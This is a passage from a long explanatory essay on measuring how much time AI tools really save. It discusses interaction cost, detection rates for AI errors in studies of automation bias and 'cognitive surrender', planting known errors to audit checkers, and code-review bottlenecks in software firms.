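The user's tokens stand for the effort of writing, and the AI's tokens for the effort of reading. Reading gets half the weight because people usually read faster than they write, so a user who writes 300 tokens and receives 2,000 has a total effort of 1,300. The researchers convert each session's quality and effort to standard deviations from the average for that task, then subtract effort from quality to get the session's score. They applied this to 184 sessions of travel planning, data analysis and writing about related research, and to 42 sessions in which people made a chart. An AI judge scored the quality of the results.

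Conversations that produced travel plans with top marks ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, so the longest was about 70 times the length of the shortest. Longer conversations were associated with better writing about related research (a correlation of 0.55) but worse charts (−0.48).

Users' ratings didn't reliably reflect how much time and attention a session took. At a given level of quality, people doing the first group of tasks were less satisfied after more demanding sessions, but people who made charts were more confident in their work after them.

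In the best sessions, the AI asked for clarification or steered the task in 44% of its turns, compared with 27% in the worst sessions, where users did more of the correcting. Some of this difference comes from the scoring method, which penalises long conversations, because corrections make a conversation longer. The researchers recommend testing whether an AI that asks more questions early on saves effort.

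The researchers acknowledge that the measure misses attention, mental load, frustration and multitasking. A user who reads every line gets the same score as one who skims. The weight of one half for reading is debatable. One-sixth would be closer for someone who types 40 words a minute and reads 240, while dense code might need more than one half. The main findings held when the researchers tried other weights, but a 70-fold difference in tokens can't be taken as a 70-fold difference in minutes.

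### AI-drafted replies to patients

The same choices can change the result in medicine. In the Dutch study of AI-drafted replies, clinicians who kept a fair part of the draft took about as long as those who started without one, but wrote longer replies. Their time per word was about 2.8 seconds instead of 4.6, a reduction of 39%. A vendor could therefore report a 39% saving from the same records that a hospital manager could use to report no saving. The manager's measure is better if the patient needed only an answer, but the extra words may be worth something if patients find them helpful.

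Whether a study counts failed drafts also affects how much time AI appears to save. Clinicians discarded most of the wording in over half of the drafts they started from, and those replies were the slowest. Averaged over kept and discarded drafts, a reply that began from a draft took about 163 seconds, six more than one that began from a blank page. This comparison is rough because the times are medians. Counting only the drafts that clinicians kept would show a small saving instead.

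Even the full comparison is flawed, because clinicians chose when to use a draft. A hospital could get a cleaner result by showing drafts for a random selection of messages and comparing all of those messages with all the others. This would also count the time clinicians spend reading drafts they decide not to use.

To measure how AI note-taking affects doctors' time, a hospital should time the whole visit and all later editing. A tool that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note might reduce typing, but the doctor may say more of the findings aloud for the recording, or correct the note in the evening. A log of time spent in the note would miss the extra talking, and a log that covers only clinic hours would miss the evening's work. The hospital should also decide in advance how to treat a note left open over lunch, because a few similar cases made the main estimate in the Manchester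 police trial imprecise.

### A procedure for measuring interaction cost

1. **Define the tasks first.** Before anyone knows whether they can use AI, write down each task, what counts as finished, and how long the person expects it to take by hand. Keep a list of the tasks people hold back.
2. **Log active minutes.** Record asking, waiting, checking, correcting and returning to interrupted work separately, and include attempts that people abandon. Add the time colleagues spend on the result, since Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that review times rise when firms adopt AI agents. Check some of the records against screen recordings.
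3. **Choose a baseline.** The best one is a random choice, task by task, between working with and without AI. If people refuse, try a shorter trial with higher pay, or compare a new tool with an old one and report only the difference between them.
4. **Count waiting by what the person loses.** Suppose an agent runs for 20 minutes, and its user does 15 minutes of useful work on something else and then needs 4 minutes to pick up the thread. The cost is 5 + 4 = 9 minutes. If someone supervises three agents for an hour, divide that hour among the three tasks instead of counting it three times.
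5. **Measure effort and quality separately.** A short effort rating after each task shows whether people are paying for saved minutes with fatigue. Someone who doesn't know which version used AI should judge the finished work.

An estimate of the time AI saves is suspect if it comes from asking people how much time they saved, leaves out failed drafts, or covers only the tasks people chose to give to AI. It is also suspect if it relies on a guess at how long an average worker would take without AI, when the user is a specialist who would have been faster. A checking time close to zero may mean that the output was easy to check or that nobody read it.

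## Estimating the errors that people miss

A person who misses a bad draft saves the time it would take to redo it. Take the 60-minute report again, with 5 minutes of asking, 15 of checking and one bad draft in five, but suppose that its author now catches only some of the bad drafts, and that each one she misses loses somebody the equivalent of 300 minutes later. When she writes by hand, 5% of her reports are also bad, so a report by hand takes an average of 60 + 0.05 × 300 = 75 minutes once those later losses are included.

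With AI and a detection rate of D, a report costs

20 + 0.2 × D × 75 + 0.2 × (1 − D) × 300

The middle term covers the bad drafts she catches and redoes by hand, and the last term covers those she misses. Subtracting the total from 75 leaves a net gain of 45 × D − 5 minutes.

| Bad drafts caught | Measured time saved | Finished reports that are bad | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 min | 1% | 40 min |
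| 60% | 32.8 min | 8.6% | 22 min |
| 30% | 36.4 min | 14.3% | 8.5 min |
| None | 40 min | 20% | −5 min |

Ranking these four authors by speed would put them in exactly the wrong order. Using the AI breaks even when the author catches about 11% of bad drafts, but her finished reports are as reliable as the ones she writes by hand only if she catches about 79%.

The table also includes 15 minutes for checking, however little she finds. If she skipped the checking, her net gain would be 10 minutes. Checking is therefore worth the time only if it catches more than a third of the bad drafts, and an author who catches 30% would do slightly better not to check. These results depend on the time lost to a missed error. If that is 600 minutes instead of 300, the net gain at a 60% detection rate falls to 11 minutes, and at 30% it becomes a loss of 19 minutes.

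### Experiments in flight simulators

Psychologists were measuring detection rates long before language models existed, mostly in simulated cockpits. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

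After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. But when people only had to watch for malfunctions, they did it very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference. A firm that measures detection rates by giving people one document to check and nothing else to do will therefore probably overestimate how many errors someone catches when checking AI drafts between meetings.

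In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. In her study, 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights, in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at points on a map and watched four gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that every other instrument was always right.

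Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still made them better overall:

| Average number of correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
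|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 12 events it missed or got wrong | 11.83 | 5.64 |
| All 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses where it worked and removed about 6 where it failed. A worse aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five, if people responded to it in the same way. But these totals count every event equally, and an aid that helps with routine events can still do harm if its few failures happen on dangerous ones.

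Too much trust in the aid doesn't easily explain these results, because the students thought it was about 82% accurate when it was 94% accurate, and they followed it anyway. They also reported finding the task as difficult as the other group did and putting in as much effort, so a survey asking whether they were being careful would have missed the problem.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't remove it. They also conclude that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues reported that wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists reading mammograms less accurate at every level of experience, though the less experienced seemed more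 likely to follow the system. An employer therefore has to measure a senior checker's detection rate rather than assume it is high.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose fourfold. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also affects trained radiologists, airport security officers, and drivers watching for hazards.

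People detect a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which matters for AI because better models make fewer errors. Suppose that the share of bad drafts in the report-writing example falls from 20% to 2%, and that this lowers the author's detection rate from 60% to 30%. The bad drafts she misses then fall from 8% of all drafts to 1.4%. A firm that still used the old detection rate would estimate 0.8%, a little over half the true figure. The better model is still a large improvement. Similarly, in Wolfe's experiment, targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose only fourfold, so the total number of missed targets fell by a factor of about 12.

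An overall detection rate can hide very poor detection of particular errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, compares this to mammography, where about one case in 100 has cancer but any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. Similarly, someone who checks AI drafts may catch the wrong dates that come up every week but miss the invented legal precedent that comes up once a year.

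Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to haste. People get used to answering "nothing there", answer faster and faster, and can correct many of the resulting mistakes if they get the chance. But making people slow down didn't help when Wolfe and colleagues tried it. They tested seven remedies, including this one and having two people search together, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. The successful remedy was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. Afterwards, people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

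False alarms also waste time. If the report's author wrongly rejects 5% of the good drafts and redoes them by hand, she loses an average of 3 minutes per report.

These experiments all involve searching pictures. Checking a document for errors is different because a wrong claim may look exactly like a right one, so the fourfold figure doesn't apply directly to text. It is reasonable to guess that the effect has the same direction in text, and a firm can test this by measuring again what share of errors people catch after each major change of model.

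### Doctors with faulty advice

Recent trials with doctors show that measuring only time can also make AI look less useful than it is. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer.

Other trials deliberately give doctors bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues, whose work *AI Consilium* also summarises, found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that pictures explaining the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians were trained to use AI and could decide whether to consult it. One group received recommendations with errors, and the other received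 recommendations without them.

Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, 14 percentage points higher than the group whose advice included errors. The gap was 18.3 points for the diagnosis that physicians ranked first. Both groups had AI, so the gap doesn't show a reduction from exposure to AI, as Patel describes it. It shows how much worse faulty advice is than good advice, and some of that difference comes from losing the benefit of the good advice. A trial would need a third group working without AI to find out whether faulty advice is worse than none.

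Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, compared each physician's answers with and without AI. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw an answer from a language model that searches and cites medical texts, judged whether each citation supported the model's answer, and could change their own.

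Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these cases (65%), which is a kind of detection rate for AI errors.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted the AI's right answer after a wrong one | Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong |
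|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 35% (8 of 23) |
| None supports it | 34% (17 of 50) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Physicians who thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct answer. The citations may have persuaded them, but Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, so physicians who already found the AI's answer plausible may have read the citations more generously. The percentages in the last column are also imprecise because there were only 48 cases.

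The 65% is probably too high for everyday use. These physicians had written down their own answers before they saw the AI's, and the study required them to examine the AI's sources. Someone who reads the AI's answer first has no answer of their own to compare it with. Detection rates therefore depend on how people work, so a firm can find out how well its staff catch errors only by testing them with the steps in their usual order.

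### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, set no such requirement. They ran three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people want to say 10. Each participant typed answers to seven puzzles, and some had an optional chat window with GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the AI give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation.

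In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants who had access to the chat window opened it for a little over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed the AI 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong, so they detected only 20% of its errors.

The next table gives the share of puzzles people solved. Its last two columns include puzzles for which they never opened the chat window.

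| | No AI available | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary pay | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had a 30-second limit per puzzle. Time pressure made people less accurate with or without AI. But it didn't clearly change how well they told right advice from wrong, and they followed wrong advice 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it.

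In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer they gave, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they requested from the AI, compared with 20% among the other participants. They also followed the AI's right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still solved far fewer puzzles when they could consult an AI that gave wrong answers than when they had no AI.

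Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing a defined job to a tool such as a calculator. The results show clearly that people accepted wrong answers, but they are weaker evidence that people did so with minimal scrutiny. The AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and without AI, participants got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some participants may have thought about the AI's answer and accepted it because it matched their own mistake.

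People in the first experiment solved 46% of the puzzles alone, so if they had tried to solve each puzzle before comparing answers, they would have rejected roughly 46% of the wrong advice. They rejected 20%. The comparison isn't exact, because people probably opened the chat window for the puzzles they found hardest, but the gap is large enough that they may have left much of the advice unchecked.

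These were also puzzles on which almost any help is useful. People with the chat window solved about 51% of them, averaged over right and wrong advice. That is slightly more than people without it solved, even though the AI was wrong half of the time. By the same figures, they would have done no worse than people without it if the AI had been right only 37% of the time. Wrong advice could lower accuracy much more for an accountant who is right 95% of the time when working alone.

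The participants' confidence would not have helped anyone spot their errors. In the first experiment, people with AI rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for those without it, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third, participants were about as confident when the AI was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right. People also varied a lot in how many wrong answers they accepted. Those who trusted AI more accepted more, while those who did well on a short intelligence test accepted fewer, at least in the first experiment. A detection rate measured on a few enthusiastic volunteers may therefore not apply to the rest of a firm.

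### How much checking was warranted?

A missed error doesn't prove that someone was careless. Around 2000, the psychologist Neville Moray and the systems engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to the research on complacency. Someone watching several things has to divide their attention, and a system that rarely fails needs only an occasional look. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. Before calling that complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

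The report-writing example shows why the benchmark matters. Checking takes 15 minutes and catches 60% of bad drafts. Each bad draft caught saves 300 − 75 = 225 minutes. Two hypothetical authors never check.

| Share of drafts that are bad | Value of checking | Cost of checking | Effect of not checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27 min | 15 min | Loses 12 min per report |
| 5% | 6.75 min | 15 min | Saves 8.25 min per report |

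Both authors have a detection rate of zero, but only the first is complacent. For the second, checking makes sense only if it becomes faster or better, or if a missed error costs more than 300 minutes. (The benchmark counts losses to everyone. A worker who bears only part of the loss would stop checking sooner, for the reasons in Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model.)

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* builds such a benchmark for a flight simulation with several tasks. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty, which is the same however reliable the automation is. The researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention inefficiently. But these people became more efficient over time,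 whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

Defenders of the complacency account can answer with cases in which checking took almost no effort. Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid's message and believed that nearly one in five of its instructions was wrong, yet they followed two-thirds of the wrong ones. That is hard to call an efficient use of attention, although the joystick task did keep them busy. The 2010 review takes a middle position, giving attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias without treating the resulting errors as harmless.

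Several common study designs can't settle the dispute. Comparing people who have an aid with people who have none shows that the aid causes misses, but looking less may be sensible when an aid is also monitoring. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh removed the other tasks, but the result fits both accounts, because a person with nothing else to do can watch constantly without neglecting other work.

A better design records what people look at and compares it with the best schedule of checking for the payoffs they face. Eye tracking can record this, and so can a display that makes people click to open each source. Another option is to remove the effort of looking, as Skitka did in scenario studies that made the computer's recommendation and the instrument readings equally prominent. If people side with the computer when the contradiction is right in front of them, they can't have missed it by looking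 elsewhere.

Researchers can also tell people the error rate and the stakes, vary each separately, and see whether checking changes by the amount the benchmark predicts. Shaw and Nave's third experiment is close to this design, but it changed pay and feedback together. People may have rejected more wrong answers because they tried harder for the money, or because they learned from the feedback that the AI was often wrong.

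Chanda and colleagues' study suggests that people can miss errors because checking misleads them, a cause that neither side of the dispute emphasises. The physicians had worked out the right answer and examined the AI's sources, but they still gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. Telling such people to check more often would probably do little.

The cause of a missed error matters only for choosing a remedy. It does not change the estimate of the net gain, because the same detection rate goes into the formula whatever the cause.

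### Planting known errors

Nobody can count the errors that everyone has missed, but a firm can put known errors into ordinary work and count how many its checkers find. Yin and colleagues proposed planted errors as a way to pay people for checking, and a firm can use the same errors to measure its checkers' detection rate.

Suppose a firm plants 20 errors in a month's drafts and the checkers find 12, for an estimated detection rate of 60%. They also find real errors in 30 of the month's 250 drafts. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, about 30 / 0.6 = 50 drafts had real errors, and the checkers missed 20 of them. The planted errors therefore also give an estimate of how often the AI is wrong, here 50 / 250 = 20%.

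Twenty errors are too few for a precise answer, as the usual 95% confidence intervals show.

| Errors planted | Found | Detection rate | Net gain per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% | 12 to 30 min |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | 18 to 26 min |

With 20 planted errors, the number of bad drafts that slipped through in the month could be anywhere from about 8 to 48. The firm would learn even less about this from a time log.

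The planted errors should go into normal work, with the usual deadlines and interruptions, because people catch unusually many errors when that is all they are watching for. Checkers should know that the firm plants errors, but not when or where. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the work leaves the firm, so the method shouldn't be used where missing one could hurt a patient. The firm should also count the good drafts that checkers reject, because otherwise a checker who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

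The method's greatest weakness is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Changing a figure is much easier than imitating a missing argument or a subtly wrong interpretation. Suppose that checkers find 90% of planted wrong figures and 30% of planted omissions. If the firm plants equal numbers of both, it will estimate a detection rate of 60%. But if four in five of the AI's real errors are omissions, the true rate is 42%, and the net gain is about 14 minutes per report instead of 22.

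Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes, which makes the errors more realistic. But most of the mistakes a firm knows about are ones that somebody caught, so they are easier to catch than average. The collection should also include errors that were found only later, through complaints, audits or failed projects.

Planting errors can also change the share of errors that people find. If 1% of drafts are bad and the firm adds errors to another 5%, errors become six times as common, and Wolfe's results suggest that people will find a larger share of them. The measured rate would then overstate the share they find in a month without planted errors. Planting errors in only 1% of drafts would affect people's checking less, but the firm would need 10,000 drafts to plant 100 errors.

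Some researchers want this side effect and test planted targets as a way to keep people alert. But in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding planted targets did not make screening more sensitive than the simpler method of having two people read each image.

A firm can check its estimate by auditing a random sample of approved work. An expert who has plenty of time, and ideally has not seen the AI's version, redoes the task or traces each claim to its source. This takes far longer per document than planting errors, but the errors it finds are real. If the expert finds bad drafts in 8% of the approved work and the planted errors implied 2%, the planted errors were too easy to catch. Audits also miss errors, and an expert who shares the checkers' blind spots will miss the same ones they did.

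## Review queues and the output of a whole firm

Someone who finishes a task sooner with AI often has to pass it to a colleague for review. If reviewers work no faster than before, the firm may produce little more. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one step that appears in final output. If programmers write 40% more code and their firm finishes 10% more features, pass-through is 25%.

The best evidence comes from software, where nearly every step is recorded with a timestamp. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a colleague reviews before they are added to the main program.

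### Why a little more work can mean a much longer wait

Imagine that one person reviews every change to a program. Changes arrive at random, and reviews vary in length but take an hour on average. Queueing theory gives the average time a change waits before she starts on it:

wait = load / (1 − load) × average review time

A reviewer's load is the share of her reviewing hours that the work fills. At a load of 70%, a change waits 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 hours. If AI lets her colleagues submit 23% more changes, her load rises to 86% and the wait to 6.2 hours, about 2.7 times as long. The wait grows this much because she has less than half as many spare reviewing hours in which to clear a sudden rush of changes.

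| Load before | Wait before | Wait after 23% more submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 h | 1.6 h |
| 70% | 2.3 h | 6.2 h |
| 80% | 4.0 h | 62 h |
| 85% | 5.7 h | Grows without limit |

A reviewer with a load of 80% has the equivalent of one free day a week, but the same 23% rise in submissions would leave changes waiting more than a week for her review. If every review took exactly an hour, the waits would be half as long but would grow by the same factor. Waits increase further if reviews also take longer. For a reviewer who starts with a load of 70%, 23% more submissions and 10% longer reviews would raise the wait to about 20 hours, more than eight times what it was.

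But a long queue reduces the number of finished changes only when the reviewer runs out of time. As long as the load stays below 100%, the reviewer gets to every change eventually and the firm finishes 23% more of them. Customers still get features later, and authors have to return to work they have half forgotten.

That can happen if drafts get worse. Suppose she used to send back 20% of the changes she reviewed and now sends back 40%. The average change then needs 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 reviews instead of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Even if she reviews without a break, she can approve only 7% more changes than before. Her colleagues submit 23% more, so the backlog grows every week.

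When a backlog builds up, real reviewers hurry, put off their own coding or ask someone else to help, and authors may hold back work when they know nobody will look at it. The formula therefore overestimates the longest waits, but each of these responses has drawbacks.

### Why more code can't replace review

A car factory that doubles its supply of wheels but not of engines makes no more cars. Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Near zero, the scarce input limits output. If coding grows by a factor of A while the effort of reviewing and finishing the work stays the same, output grows by a factor of

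[w × A^r + (1 − w)]^(1/r), where r = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

The weight w is the percentage by which output rises when coding rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.25, r is −3. With equal weights, doubling the amount of coding multiplies output by (0.5 / 8 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21.

| Elasticity | Output gain from twice as much coding | Output gain from unlimited coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
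| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | Unlimited |

The elasticity makes only a moderate difference to the gain from a single doubling. It matters far more as AI improves, because at an elasticity of 0.25 the first doubling already delivers most of the gain that coding can ever bring.

The table assumes that nobody changes jobs. Suppose a firm divides 100 hours equally between coding and review, coding becomes twice as productive, and people can then move between the two. At an elasticity of 0.25, moving about 13 hours from coding to review maximizes output and raises the gain from 21% to 35%. If coding took no time and everyone reviewed, output would grow by 152% instead of 26%. A firm can therefore avoid part of the limit by turning its coders into reviewers, provided they are able to do the work.

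### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compare three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as someone types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a whole task and return a pull request. They match each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, to keep undetected AI users out of the comparison group.

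The next table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A project here is a separate code repository that the developer contributed to, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
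| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

Some summaries of the paper give increases of 741% in code and 20% in releases, and others give 180% and 30%. The first pair is for interactive agents alone. The second is the total across generations, and its 180% is for commits. Autonomous agents can't publish releases themselves, so they count towards the 180% but not the 30%. Without them, commits rise by about 145%, and the percentage rise in releases is about 21% of the rise in commits instead of 17%.

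Agents tend to write wordy code, so the 741% figure surely overstates how much more work the developers did. But wordiness can't explain why commits rose by 109% and releases by only 20%. Developers who use AI might split their work into more commits, which would exaggerate that gap. Demirer and colleagues reply that the average commit did not get shorter, but a commit of the same length may contain less work if the code is wordier.

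They estimate the elasticity from the autocomplete figures, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. They apply the formula above five times, once for each step from lines of code to releases, and find that an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the work from the previous stage fit best. With these values, unlimited work from the previous stage raises a stage's output by only 59%, and the gain shrinks again at every later stage. The formula turns autocomplete's 228% gain in lines of code into a 9% gain in releases, close to the 10% they measured.

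The same formula also gives about 9% with unlimited code. If the fitted values are right, autocomplete had already produced almost all the increase in releases that faster code-writing alone could bring. Interactive agents increased releases by about twice as much, presumably because they also help people organise changes and prepare them for review.

The estimate of 0.25 is rough because it comes from fitting two numbers to five results. It also assumes that every stage works the same way and that developers don't move their hours to later stages. The researchers call the exercise suggestive. It doesn't show whether the scarce input is review, testing, design or the decision to publish. CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, has data on 28 million workflows that are consistent with any of these. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the data show a lot of activity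 on unfinished versions of programs, while the flow of changes into main versions was flat or falling.

The averages also count each developer equally, although the effects varied widely. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active quarter, who write most of the code. The effect on releases was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code and close to zero for those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex. This difference may reflect who chose each tool as much as the tools themselves.

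Publishing more software does not necessarily lead to more use. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not increase. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or people have no attention to spare for them. They conclude that the extra apps did not give people better matches for their tastes. That goes a little far, because an app with few users can still be very useful to them.

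### What happened inside firms

Most commercial software is private, so public GitHub projects are weak evidence about ordinary companies. Chen and Stratton use records from Jellyfish, which helps firms track their engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a program for tracking work. The researchers compare changes at firms that adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it or never did.

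Early AI assistants, which suggested code or answered questions, had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects on code but no significant effect on the number of Jira tasks that firms completed, which the researchers used to measure finished work. They found that agents did not make those tasks longer, at least according to a model's predictions of how long each should take.

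A November version adds five months of data. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes its results, and *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same sample of 720,542 developers at 655 firms. The next table compares the effects of agents in the two versions.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
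| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Completed tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The August version ruled out an increase in completed tasks of more than 12%, but the November estimate is higher than that. The difference may be due to the change in the set of firms, to improvements in agents between March and August, or to firms having more time to adapt. The paper's conclusion has changed from no measurable gain to a gain about a third as large as the increase in code, so citations should specify the version.

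In the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change. Firms put 22.7% less labour into coding and 43.4% more into review, so much of the time saved on coding went into reading other people's code. If the combined hours stayed the same, every 100 hours went from about 66 of coding and 34 of review to 51 and 49.

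Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A firm with 50 reviewers may have dozens of short queues, each with one or two people qualified to do the reviews. A new reviewer can't take work from the longest queue until they have learned that part of the program.

The August version found no significant effect on employment. For agents, it rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but its estimate for engineers is less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%.

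### What reviewers say about the extra work

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The interviewees had unusually heavy review loads. The researchers emailed the survey to developers chosen at random, and only about 9% of them gave usable answers.

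| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Yes | No, the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Reviewing is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Authors more often can't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| My reviews are less thorough than I want more often | 47% | 19% |
| I feel pressure to review faster more often | 42% | 13% |

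Review is more of a burden partly because reviewers can no longer read a trusted colleague's work quickly and save the slow reading for beginners. One interviewee now scrutinizes every pull request as closely as he would an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the author has read. Another tried to coach a colleague through a change and found that the colleague was just passing the comments on to an AI agent.

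The randomly sampled survey respondents were less negative than the interviewees on some points. Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who did not address comments properly, but survey respondents said both had become slightly less common. They also reported no clear change in how often code arrived without adequate tests. The busiest reviewers may see the worst of the problem, so a firm that asks only them could overestimate how widespread it is.

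Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to review code. Most said it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet people who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that a heavy load drives people to use AI, which is plausible, but the benefit remains unmeasured. Some reviewers may also think AI makes them faster when it doesn't, as the developers in METR's first trial did. AI comments also create new checking work, since 54% said the comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 28% said they were hard or slow to verify at least that often.

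Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year and that the average change submitted by a person contained 105.9% more lines. They attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents. Multiplying the two increases gives about three times as many lines per developer. If review time grew in proportion, work that once filled 70% of one reviewer's hours would now need more than two full-time reviewers. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta now lets an automated system approve some low-risk changes.

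These are trends at one company with no comparison group, and they don't measure how much finished software Meta gained. The pressure on reviewers also takes different forms at different firms. Meta's changes roughly doubled in length, while the average pull request at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study grew by about 6%, because lines of code rose only slightly faster than the number of pull requests.

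### Other explanations for the gap

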